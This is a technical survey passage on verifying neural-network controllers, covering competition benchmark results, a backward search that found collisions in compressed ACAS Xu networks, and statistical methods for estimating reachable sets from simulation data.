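| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller initial set only | – |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | inconclusive | – |
| Navigation, set-trained controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | – | smaller initial set only | – |
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | smaller initial set only | inconclusive | – | – |

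Whenever two of the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach returned a verdict on the same instance, they agreed, including on the failures. For example, JuliaReach showed that the airplane leaves its permitted region within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds, when every uncertain variable starts at its highest value.

The tools solved almost no new problems between 2024 and 2026. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, counted only one more verified instance than in 2024, on the same 12 benchmarks. The 2026 verdicts were essentially the same as those in 2025, when a fifth tool, NNV, also took part. The main change in 2026 was that JuliaReach became faster on several problems after its developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries. Its proof for the double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40.

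The immrax results are harder to compare because immrax assumes a controller that updates continuously, which reverses the verdict on the single-pendulum benchmark. The published results conflict on attitude control, where the task is to keep a rotating body out of an unsafe set. Sasaki and colleagues mark this benchmark as falsified in their table of immrax results but write in the text that immrax verified it. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues have the same mismatch in their 2025 results, but they also state in their discussion that immrax found a counterexample.

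### How much the proofs cover

A proof in this competition covers less than the benchmark's name may suggest. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, but only when the front car starts at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the following car at 30 to 30.2 m/s. Covering every pair of speeds between 20 and 35 m/s in pieces of that size would take 75 × 75 = 5,625 runs. At CORA's 3.2 seconds per run, that is about five hours, which is practical. But this covers only two of the six state variables, and each further variable multiplies the number of runs.

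The benchmarks also contain almost no disturbances. Most assume that the plant follows its equations exactly. The unicycle, a simple model of a car, has an error term in its acceleration, but it never exceeds 0.0001. JuliaReach treats the error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that changes during the run.

The other source of uncertainty is the pilot in a benchmark called VerticalCAS. Once a second, a set of networks advises the pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. The specification requires safety for every choice, but the tools checked only two fixed rules. Under the first, the pilot always takes the middle acceleration, and under the second, always the one that brings the two aircraft closer. With an initial climb rate of -22.5 feet per second, the encounter is safe under the first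 rule and unsafe under the second. Even a proof of safety under the second rule would not fully meet the specification, because the choice that brings the aircraft closest in the next second may not be the most dangerous one over the whole encounter.

### What makes a proof expensive

The number of state variables only partly explains what the tools could verify. The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the controller brings the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and keeps it there, with a horizon of five seconds. Spacecraft docking has only four state variables and a linear plant, yet no tool could prove its specification for the full set of initial states.

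The size of the initial set matters at least as much. The quadrotor's three position and three velocity variables may each start anywhere within 0.4 of zero, while its angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. CROWN-Reach had to split this set into 1,024 boxes by dividing each position range into eight and one velocity range into two. The proof took 3,466 seconds, even though CROWN-Reach analyzed the boxes in parallel. Dividing all six ranges into eight would have made 262,144 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when each of the six variables started within 0.004 of zero. Each range is then a hundred times narrower, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original set by volume.

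On attitude control, by contrast, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all finished in under eight seconds. The problem has six state variables and a controller with as many hidden neurons as the quadrotor's, but each variable starts within an interval only 0.01 wide.

A longer horizon or a higher control frequency means more passes through the network, and each pass can add to the excess. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart and updates its output every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. That is 500 control periods, while no other benchmark has more than 50. If the excess grew by just 1% per period, it would increase by a factor of 1.6 over 50 periods and 145 over 500.

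CartPole also requires great precision. From the eighth second on, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero, although the position and angle may each start up to 0.1 away. CORA proved this only after its developers cut the initial range of every variable to 40% of its original width, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume. CROWN-Reach was inconclusive on a task listed as "Balancing", which is evidently the same problem. CartPole therefore remains unsolved as originally stated.

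The form of the specification can make a proof harder too. In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft approaching another must keep its speed below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

Speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary of the forbidden set is curved. Sasaki and colleagues say the benchmark is still unsolved because this specification is nonlinear.

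Another likely difficulty is that the initial set almost touches the forbidden set. The highest permitted starting speed is 0.396, and the limit at the nearest permitted starting point is 0.403, so a tool has almost no room for over-approximation, even in the first moments. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of initial velocities, the highest starting speed fell to 0.198 and the proof succeeded. CORA's reachable set also grew enormously over the 40 seconds, although simulated runs appeared stable, so CORA would probably have failed with a simpler specification too.

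### Training a controller so that it can be verified

The navigation benchmark tests whether the way a controller is trained can make the proof easier. A robot starts near (3, 3) and must be near the origin after six seconds, without hitting a square obstacle directly between the two. The benchmark has two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which works with individual states. The other comes from a training procedure that represented uncertainty about the state as a set and adjusted the weights based on the whole set.

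CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and had to split the initial set repeatedly. It verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds, about 180 times faster. CROWN-Reach took 135 seconds and 640 boxes for the standard controller, but 22 seconds and 25 boxes for the set-trained one. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller, and the same was true of NNV in 2025. The standard controller is just as safe in this task, since CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that it meets the specification, but its proof is harder to find.

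Two equally safe networks can differ in this way. For example, suppose one network computes -0.5 ReLU(x), while another computes 10 ReLU(x) - 10.5 ReLU(x) using two separate hidden units. Both compute the same function, and its output is always in [-0.5, 0] for x between -1 and 1. With well-chosen slopes, CROWN's straight-line bounds give exactly this range for the first network. For the second, the tightest range they can give is [-5.25, 5], because CROWN bounds each unit separately and doesn't account for the two almost canceling.

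Ordinary training does not favour the first network, since the two give identical outputs at every state. Training on sets can favour the first if it computes the sets with bounds of this kind, because the second network then produces much larger sets. CORA can train networks by passing zonotopes through them, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). immrax is designed so that a training procedure can differentiate through the entire closed-loop analysis and adjust the weights to improve the guarantee.

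The navigation results come from one pair of controllers on one task, so they do not show how large the gain would be elsewhere. The gain also depends on the tool. It was a factor of six with CROWN-Reach and 180 with CORA. The result still matters in practice, because engineers who plan to verify a controller can choose a training method that makes verification easier.

### Why much larger networks can be checked in isolation

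VNN-COMP is a similar competition for open-loop verification. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A typical property is an image classifier's robustness to small changes in a picture. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 round had 25 benchmarks and that seven tools completed it.

The largest networks in VNN-COMP are far larger than any in ARCH-COMP. One benchmark in both the 2025 and 2026 rounds uses VGGNet16, an image classifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 138 million parameters, whereas the quadrotor controller has fewer than 10,000. Developers enter their tools on networks of this size, though the tools may not be able to prove every property set for them.

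The best tool for analyzing single passes is not necessarily the best for closed loops, as the results of tools that have entered both competitions show. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2025, when CORA came fourth. In closed loops, CORA was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, while CROWN-Reach was three times faster than CORA on the standard navigation controller.

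One reason is that an open-loop proof can often succeed with loose bounds. To show that a classifier's label doesn't change, a tool needs to prove only that the correct label's score stays above the others. If the true margin is 5 and the tool can guarantee only 0.1, the proof still succeeds and the lost precision has no further effect. In a closed loop, the looseness in one control period's bounds carries over into the next.

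Splitting is also more useful in a single pass, because a tool can discard each piece of the input set once it has proved the property for that piece. In a closed loop, the tool must carry each piece through all the remaining control periods, where the piece may grow and need splitting again. The tool must also enclose the plant's motion in every period, which VNN-COMP does not require.

Some questions about closed loops can be turned into open-loop ones. A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state, and if that number falls at every step, the system settles towards its target. A verifier needs to check only one step from each state in a region, so errors don't build up over time. VNN-COMP 2026 included a benchmark on Lyapunov stability for neural controllers and another on neural certificates for control systems. Neural certificates are networks that serve as evidence that a controller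 is safe or stable. The networks in both benchmarks are tiny even by ARCH-COMP standards. Ladner and colleagues list 275 parameters for the first benchmark and 1,000 to 4,000 for the second.

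## Working backward from collisions in an aircraft avoidance network

The forward tools can prove that a controller is safe when it starts from a small set of states, but an aircraft may meet another from any direction and at almost any speed. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, must handle all these encounters. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories to the aircraft it protects, called the ownship. These are a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), and "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn.

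The designers of an early prototype computed the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. Even after they thinned it out, the table took up 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes neural networks that approximate the table in a thousandth of the space. In the paper's simulations, the networks made the system safer and more efficient.

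The compressed prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

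In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that these networks prevent collisions but found that they do not.

### Why the open-loop proofs were not enough

The networks were already well known among verification researchers. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) had checked ten open-loop properties of them in *Reluplex*. Their verifier, also called Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks a property. It first gives every neuron a value that satisfies the weighted sums, even if some ReLU outputs are wrong for their inputs, and then repairs these errors one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times, so it never has to go through all 2^300 patterns.

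Some of the properties held on every network tested. Property 8 failed on an input where a network's output differed from the table. Reluplex timed out on Property 7, and on four of the 45 networks for Property 1. The ten properties became a standard test. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) turned them into 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses one of them to compare tools.

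Property 3 shows how little such a proof can tell us about collisions. It requires that a network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and coming towards the ownship. It covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, ownship speeds of at least 980 ft/s and intruder speeds of at least 960 ft/s. All 42 networks tested have this property. But at those speeds the aircraft close at about 1,940 ft/s or more, so if they are at the same altitude they will be within 500 ft of each other in less than 0.7 seconds. Even a strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 ft sideways in that time, so although the networks give the right kind of advice, no advice can help.

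A useful proof would have to show that the system never lets the aircraft get into that situation. Whether it does depends on how the ownship moves after each advisory and on what the networks advise in the following seconds, and an open-loop property covers neither. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

### The system that Bak and Tran analyzed

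Bak and Tran assume that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. These conditions are much easier than those a real system would face, so the system should at least be safe under them.

An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range. It ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 ft horizontally with no vertical separation left. The ownship may fly at 100 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, each on any heading.

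Working backward from collisions leaves fewer cases to check. Two aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 ft/s, so an intruder may enter the system's range anywhere in a ring 2,400 ft wide. That ring has about 1,200 times the area of the 500-ft circle in which a collision happens.

### The backward search

The method first makes a small change to the controller so that it rounds the state to a grid before running a network. On the coarsest grid, the cells are 500 ft wide in position, 100 ft/s wide in each speed and 1.5 degrees wide in heading. All states in a cell give the network the same inputs, so one run of the network gives the advisory for the whole cell. The method needs no bounds on individual layers, and it works for a network of any size or type.

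The search then has five steps:

1. Cut the set of collision states into pieces along the grid lines. Only relative positions and headings matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. The collision circle needs 4 squares. There are 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed and 240 of ownship heading, along with 5 possible last advisories and 2 vertical cases (level flight, or a vertical separation that is running out). This makes 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 pieces.
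2. Take one piece S and the advisory that the ownship followed during the last second. Compute P, the set of all states from which that advisory leads into S one second later.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, find the grid cells that overlap P and run the matching network once on each. Keep the cells in which it issues the advisory from step 2.
4. If a cell that remains lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, stop. The rounded system has a path from a legitimate start to a collision.
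5. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the part of P that remains. If the network gave the required advisory in every cell, P stays in one piece. If not, cut it along the grid lines and follow each part separately. A branch of the search ends when no cell remains.

Step 2 is exact. The turn rate is constant during each second, so the positions and velocities at the end are a fixed matrix times those at the start. Multiplying S by the inverse of that matrix gives P. The sets are polytopes, and a linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so no wrapping error builds up however many seconds the search goes back.

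### What the two theorems cover

The first theorem is that the search is sound. If it finds no path for any of the pieces, the rounded system never goes from a legitimate start to a collision. Suppose the system did have a path from a legitimate start to a collision. The last state would lie in one of the pieces. The state before it would lie in the predecessor set P, in a cell where the network issues the required advisory, so the search would keep it. The same holds for every earlier state, so the search would eventually reach the start. In theory a path could run back forever without meeting a legitimate start, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

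The second theorem, on completeness, covers the case where the search finds a path. The program picks a starting state from the path and runs the original system from it, without rounding. If no collision follows, the program halves one of the grid widths and searches again. According to the theorem, this procedure ends with either a collision in the original system or a grid on which the rounded system is safe.

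The main part of the proof assumes that when a starting state leads to a collision in the original system, so does every state in a small ball around it, under the same advisories. Because the motion is linear and reversible, it carries this ball to an ellipsoid with nonzero volume inside the set of collision states. If the grid is fine enough, at least one whole piece fits inside the ellipsoid, and any path traced back from that piece starts in the ball. For collisions that require an exact starting state, the proof relies instead on the finite precision of computer arithmetic.

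Neither theorem can show that the original networks are safe, because the networks may give different advice in different states within one cell, while the rounded system gives the same advice throughout. The procedure could stop at a grid on which the rounded system is safe but the original still has collisions. Manufacturers could avoid this problem by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft runs the same system they verify. Bak and Tran suggest this as a route to certification and say that it usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

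### Collisions under ideal conditions

The search usually found a collision within a minute on the coarsest grid, using a server with 128 virtual processors. The original system also collided when Bak and Tran ran it from the same starting states.

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might prevent this collision, though the networks would probably need retraining.

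Another case is more worrying because the system causes the collision. The ownship is flying at 114 ft/s, and an intruder is coming up from behind at 1,100 ft/s. Their starting positions and velocities imply that they would pass about 4,300 ft apart if both flew straight. But when the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the system orders a weak right turn, and it keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, until the two aircraft are 254 ft apart.

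Bak and Tran think a third collision, after 159 seconds, probably comes from the way the system represents angles. The networks receive the intruder's direction as an angle between -180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, this number jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the aircraft have barely moved. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and a near mid-air collision follows a few seconds later.

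They don't report running the original table on these encounters, so it is unclear which faults came from compressing the table. Their result also applies only to networks made from an early prototype, not to later versions of ACAS Xu.

### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for a fast ownship. They succeeded for ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, while still allowing every intruder speed and heading. They halved the size of the cells for position and speed, which gave 16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2 pieces, or about 3.7 million. The proof took about 32 minutes.

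The proof has little practical value as it stands. It covers only speeds of about 680 to 820 miles per hour, around the speed of sound, and applies only to the rounded system. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once per second, but two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft/s can cross the whole collision circle in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

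The proof does not extend to much lower speeds either. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the search led to a collision in the original system, with the ownship at 964 ft/s and the intruder at 1,198 ft/s. The collision happens only when the aircraft start at different altitudes and lose their vertical separation during the encounter. The ownship turns right for over a minute and is 498.5 ft from the intruder when the vertical separation runs out, just inside the 500-ft limit.

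### What random simulation would have found

The system's developers had tested it with 1.5 million simulated encounters, using realistic manoeuvres and sensor noise. Bak and Tran ran the same number under their own ideal conditions, drawing the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range. They repeated this 100 times for level flight and 100 times for encounters in which the aircraft lose vertical separation.

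In level flight, batches of 1.5 million runs produced an average of 17.07 collisions each, or about one in 88,000 runs. When vertical separation was changing, the average was only 0.07, or about one in 21 million runs. At that rate, a single batch would have roughly a 93% chance of containing no collisions.

The simulations also missed whole types of collision. Almost all the failures they found in level flight had a slow ownship (mean speed 133 ft/s) and a fast intruder (mean speed 998 ft/s). One sentence in the paper reverses the two. The table compares the most extreme collisions found by each method.

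| Collision | 150 million random runs | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, level flight | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, level flight | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, changing vertical separation | 343 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

The system can be unsafe when the ownship flies faster than 500 ft/s, though an engineer with only the simulations might conclude that it is always safe at those speeds.

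Simulation, unlike the backward search, can estimate how much a collision-avoidance system reduces the overall number of near mid-air collisions. Developers usually judge a system by this measure, which depends on how often each kind of encounter occurs. A system can do well on this measure and still cause some collisions that would otherwise not have happened.

### Forward analyses of the same problem

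Forward analyses had given more reassuring results. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved the safety of HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu. They fixed the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, and the analysis took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute on 128 processors, although these networks are larger. The slower method, however, can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay.

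In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues applied two forward reachability tools, nnenum and NNV, to the five ACAS Xu networks used in level flight. They chose ten encounters with fixed speeds and let the ownship start up to 5,000 ft to either side of a chosen point and up to 200 ft ahead of or behind it. Both tools proved all ten encounters safe, but nnenum took an average of 172 seconds per encounter, while NNV took about 39 hours.

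These proofs don't contradict the collisions. Most of the simulated level-flight collisions occurred when the ownship was slower than 200 ft/s and the intruder was faster than 900 ft/s, and none of the ten encounters combines those speeds. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also used a control period of two seconds instead of one, and they note that their encounters do not cover the whole state space.

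### Work since 2023

One confirmed collision is enough to show that the original networks are not safe across their whole operating range, so researchers have moved on to harder conditions and other ways of building such a system.

In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed eight closed-loop benchmarks with progressively more uncertain variables. They thought the tools of the time could not handle full verification, in which all the variables are uncertain. They also warned that rounding may not work for controllers with more inputs, because each extra variable multiplies the number of cells.

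They also ran simulations without assuming that the intruder flies straight. In level flight with every variable sampled, the collision rate rose from 0.0008% for an intruder flying straight to between 0.04% and 0.06% for one turning at a constant rate. The paper labels these figures both as percentages and as collisions per million runs, but only the percentages are close to Bak and Tran's rate of 17 in 1.5 million. A constant turn is ordinary flying, so collisions can become at least 50 times as common even when the intruder isn't chasing the ownship.

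Open-loop proofs can establish closed-loop safety if researchers choose the property for that purpose. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start with a rule for which actions are allowed in each state and a proof that any controller obeying the rule stays safe forever. An open-loop verifier then only has to check that the network always chooses an allowed action in the states the proof covers. They applied this to a vertical collision-avoidance system related to ACAS Xu. For some scenarios they proved safety with no time limit, and for others they listed all the regions where the network breaks the rule.

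In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) correct a network's errors instead of analyzing their consequences. They run the network at every point of the original table's grid and store the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if none applies. In their best designs, the networks get at least 97% of the points right, so the list stays short. Together, the network and corrections are almost a thousand times smaller than the table for a simplified horizontal system, and more than ten times smaller for a vertical one.

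This guarantees that the compressed system agrees with the table at every grid point. The guarantee covers states between the points only if the software rounds them to the grid, as in Bak and Tran's method. It does not show that the table itself prevents collisions, and any encounter that the table handles badly will end the same way in the compressed system.

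## Estimating reachable sets from data and simulation

All the methods so far need equations for the plant, and the forward tools also need a system small enough to pass sets through. Engineers may instead have logs of a boat's movements but no accurate equations for it, or a simulator too large and complicated for any verification tool to analyze. They can still run the system many times and infer from those runs what future ones may do.

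### What a series of safe runs proves

Suppose engineers pick N starting states and disturbance sequences at random, independently of each other, and the system stays out of the forbidden set in all N runs. If a random run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 - p)^N. For any p above a limit e, this chance is less than (1 - e)^N. It is therefore at most b if

N ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 - e).

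For e = 0.001 and b = 0.01, this gives 4,603 runs. If all of them are safe, the engineers can say with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.001. The 99% means that if the true failure probability were higher than 0.001, fewer than one in a hundred series of 4,603 runs would show no failures.

The number of runs doesn't depend on how many state variables or neurons the system has. Higher confidence takes relatively few extra runs, since reducing b from one in a hundred to one in a billion takes only 4.5 times as many. Reducing e by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many.

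The same reasoning works if a few runs fail. With k failures in M runs, the bound is the largest e for which k or fewer failures would have a probability of at least b. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends this test for any estimated reachable set, however engineers obtained it. A "failure" is then a run that leaves the estimated set. The test is called the holdout method because engineers hold the test runs back when they build the set.

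The bound applies only to the distribution that the runs came from, not to every state. In the earlier example, independent random pushes almost never imitate a steady crosswind, so 4,603 simulated runs would almost certainly show no failure. The resulting bound would be correct for independent random pushes, but it would give almost no weight to the crosswind, which a worst-case guarantee has to cover.

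### From a probability to a worst case

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues show that turning a probabilistic bound into a worst-case one by adding a safety margin takes an impractical number of samples when the system has many state variables. This is true even if engineers know a Lipschitz constant for the system.

Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and a thousandth of them fail. The failures could all lie in one smaller ball, which would have radius 0.001^(1/d) because volume grows with the d-th power of the radius. This radius is 0.001 in one dimension, about 0.03 in two, and 0.56 in twelve. In twelve dimensions, a region with a probability of 0.001 can therefore have more than half the radius of the full ball, and the worst violation inside it can be as large as 0.56 L.

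To guarantee that no violation exceeds a margin γ, engineers need about (L/γ)^d random samples, where d is the number of variables. If L/γ is 10 and d is 12, that is about a trillion samples. A similar number of evenly spaced samples would give a worst-case guarantee, so random sampling would have no advantage.

Simulation can still speed up a worst-case analysis. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation only to decide where to split the input intervals. The guarantee comes from interval arithmetic, so it remains worst-case.

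### Carrying every consistent model forward

Worst-case guarantees need far less data if engineers know that the plant is linear. The plant then follows x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k), where A and B are unknown matrices and w stays within known bounds. Because of the disturbances, many pairs of matrices can explain the same data. Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes*, carry all of them forward together instead of picking the best fit:

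1. Record a series of transitions. Put the states before each transition in the columns of a matrix X-, the inputs in U-, and the states after it in X+.
2. Any model that fits the data must satisfy X+ = A X- + B U- + E, where E is a matrix of disturbances within the known bounds.
3. Stack X- on top of U- and find a matrix H that gives the identity when the stack is multiplied by it. Then [A B] = (X+ - E) H. Letting E take every allowed value gives a set of models called a matrix zonotope. It is a zonotope with matrices in place of the centre and generators.
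4. Multiply every model in this set by every combination of current state and allowed input, then add the disturbance set. The result contains every state the true system can reach at the next step.

Suppose engineers know that the lane-keeping car's closed loop has the form x(k+1) = a x(k) + w(k), with |w| at most 0.1, but don't know that a is 0.9. They record two transitions, from 1 m to 0.99 m and from -1 m to -0.81 m. The first is consistent with any a from 0.89 to 1.09, and the second with any a from 0.71 to 0.91. With the usual choice of H, the method averages the two ranges and gets 0.8 to 1.0. If a were 1, the car's offset could grow by 0.1 m per step, so the computed set overlaps the forbidden set at step 3.

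But only values of *a* from 0.89 to 0.91 fit both transitions. With any of these values, a car that starts within a metre of the centre never goes beyond 0.1/(1 - 0.91) = 1.11 m, so it stays safe. The averaged range is too wide because it lets the two disturbances vary separately, which allows combinations that would require a different value of *a* for each transition. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis from Noisy Data*, Alanwar, Koch and colleagues (2021) add equations that exclude such combinations, which turns the set into a constrained matrix zonotope. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Perturbation Theory*, Alanwar (2026) notes that these sets are tighter in practice but take much more computation.

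Without the constraints, more data may not help. If engineers recorded a thousand transitions from 1 m and -1 m, the averaged range would still be 0.2 wide, because every push could have distorted the estimate in the same direction. Recording transitions from 2 m and -2 m would halve the width. With the constraints, each new transition can narrow the range but never widen it.

The guarantee fails if a disturbance exceeds its declared bound while engineers are collecting data. If the first push had been 0.15 m, the car would have moved from 1 m to 1.05 m, and the engineers would have wrongly concluded that a is at least 0.95, which excludes the true value. They could detect this error from the second transition, because no value of a fits both, but a smaller excess could go unnoticed. The guarantee also fails if the car changes after the data are recorded, for example because its tyres wear.

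Logs from ordinary operation may not be enough either, because the matrix H exists only if the recorded states and inputs vary in enough independent directions. If a linear controller always sets u = Kx, the input never varies independently of the state, so engineers can't separate the effect of A from that of B using the data. They can fix this by adding small random changes to the input while recording.

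A set of models for A and B describes only the plant, so it stays valid when the controller changes, and engineers can use it to analyze a retrained controller without new data. This isn't true of the single number a in the example, which combines the plant with its controller.

For a nonlinear plant, the method fits a linear model, then widens the resulting reachable set by the model's errors at the recorded points and by L times δ. L is a Lipschitz constant, and δ is the greatest distance from any reachable combination of state and input to the nearest recorded one. Engineers must therefore know L and have data from everywhere the system will go, and the amount of data needed again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Alanwar lists later extensions to hybrid and time-varying systems.

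### Fitting a set to sampled trajectories

Scenario optimization doesn't require equations for the system. Engineers choose a family of shapes, such as ellipses, with d adjustable parameters. They then run the system from N random starts and find the smallest shape in the family that contains every final state. They can't reuse those runs as a holdout test, because they chose the shape to contain those final states.

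The bound therefore depends on the number of parameters. For convex problems, at most d of the samples determine the smallest shape, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, use the formula

N ≥ (2/e) (ln(1/b) + d).

An ellipse in the plane has five parameters, so the formula requires about 19,000 runs when e = 0.001 and b = 0.01. An ellipsoid in twelve dimensions has 90 parameters and requires about 189,000. A holdout test with no failures needs 4,603 runs in either case, plus those used for fitting.

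In their 2025 paper, Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues compared the two approaches on 3,000 runs, with b set to one in a billion. Their shapes were not convex, so for scenario optimization they used a version called wait-and-judge. After fitting the shape, this version removes each sample in turn and solves the problem again to count the samples that determine the shape. For the holdout method, they used some runs to fit the shape and the rest to test it. The table gives their best split for each system.

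| System | Method | Bound on the probability of leaving the set | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, 2 state variables | holdout | 0.018 | 10–15 s |
| Oscillator, 2 state variables | wait-and-judge | 0.035 | 22 min |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | holdout | 0.019 | 35–50 s |
| Quadrotor, 6 state variables | wait-and-judge | 0.051 | 5.5 h |

The bound depends heavily on how the runs are split between fitting and testing. With only ten runs for fitting, the oscillator's set was too small and the bound rose to 0.776. With only ten runs for testing, the bound was 0.874, the lowest the formula can give for ten runs even if none fails.

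These sets describe the state at one moment, but a safety check has to cover the whole trajectory. For a simple linear system with two variables, they also fitted a tube covering a series of times. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 left the tube, which gave a bound of 0.144. They say a different setting could have widened the tube and reduced the number of violations.

Smith and colleagues apply scenario optimization to a learned policy for drone racing. The state's twelve variables are the positions and velocities of the drone and its opponent. They set e = 0.1 and b = 0.001 and fit one parameter, a limit on how far two nearby trajectories can drift apart. With one parameter (d = 1), their formula gives about 158 samples. The exact condition for one parameter is the same as the no-violation bound and requires only 66.

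During the race, the drone follows the learned policy in regions that pass the check and switches to a slower, model-based controller elsewhere. In simulation, this combination won the race safely more often than the alternatives that Smith and colleagues tried. But each decision took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step.

They also point out that their bounds hold for the sampled states, not for the states the drone actually visits in a race. Suppose the policy fails in every state close behind the opponent, and these make up 1% of the sampled region. The 10% bound would still be correct even if the drone passed through those states in every race.

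### Putting a tube around a prediction

Engineers may already have a learned model that predicts where the system will go, but not how far to trust it. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to put a tube around its predictions:

1. Train the predictor on one set of runs.
2. Collect K new runs, called the calibration set. Give each a score, such as the predictor's largest error at any point in the run.
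3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (K + 1)(1 - α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable probability of a miss.
4. Use that score as the radius of a tube around each future prediction.

With 999 calibration runs and α = 0.05, the radius is the 950th smallest score. The new run's score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so there is at least a 95% probability that it is no larger than the radius. If the tube misses the forbidden set, the run is safe with at least that probability. The argument requires only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the runs would not change their joint probability. The guarantee holds for any predictor, though a bad one gives a wide tube.

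Engineers need to give each run a single score for its whole path. If they instead calculated a separate 95% interval for each of 20 time steps, a different 5% of runs could fall outside the interval at each step, so every run could leave the tube at some point. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids this by using one threshold for all times and requirements, scaled separately for each.

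The 95% is an average over all kinds of runs, so if it rains in 4% of them, the tube could miss every rainy run and still meet its guarantee. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 runs and α = 0.001, the radius is the largest score, and the average probability of a miss is at most 0.001. But for about 37% of calibration sets, the true probability exceeds 0.001. Using the 4,603 runs required by the no-violation bound reduces the chance of exceeding 0.001 to 1%.

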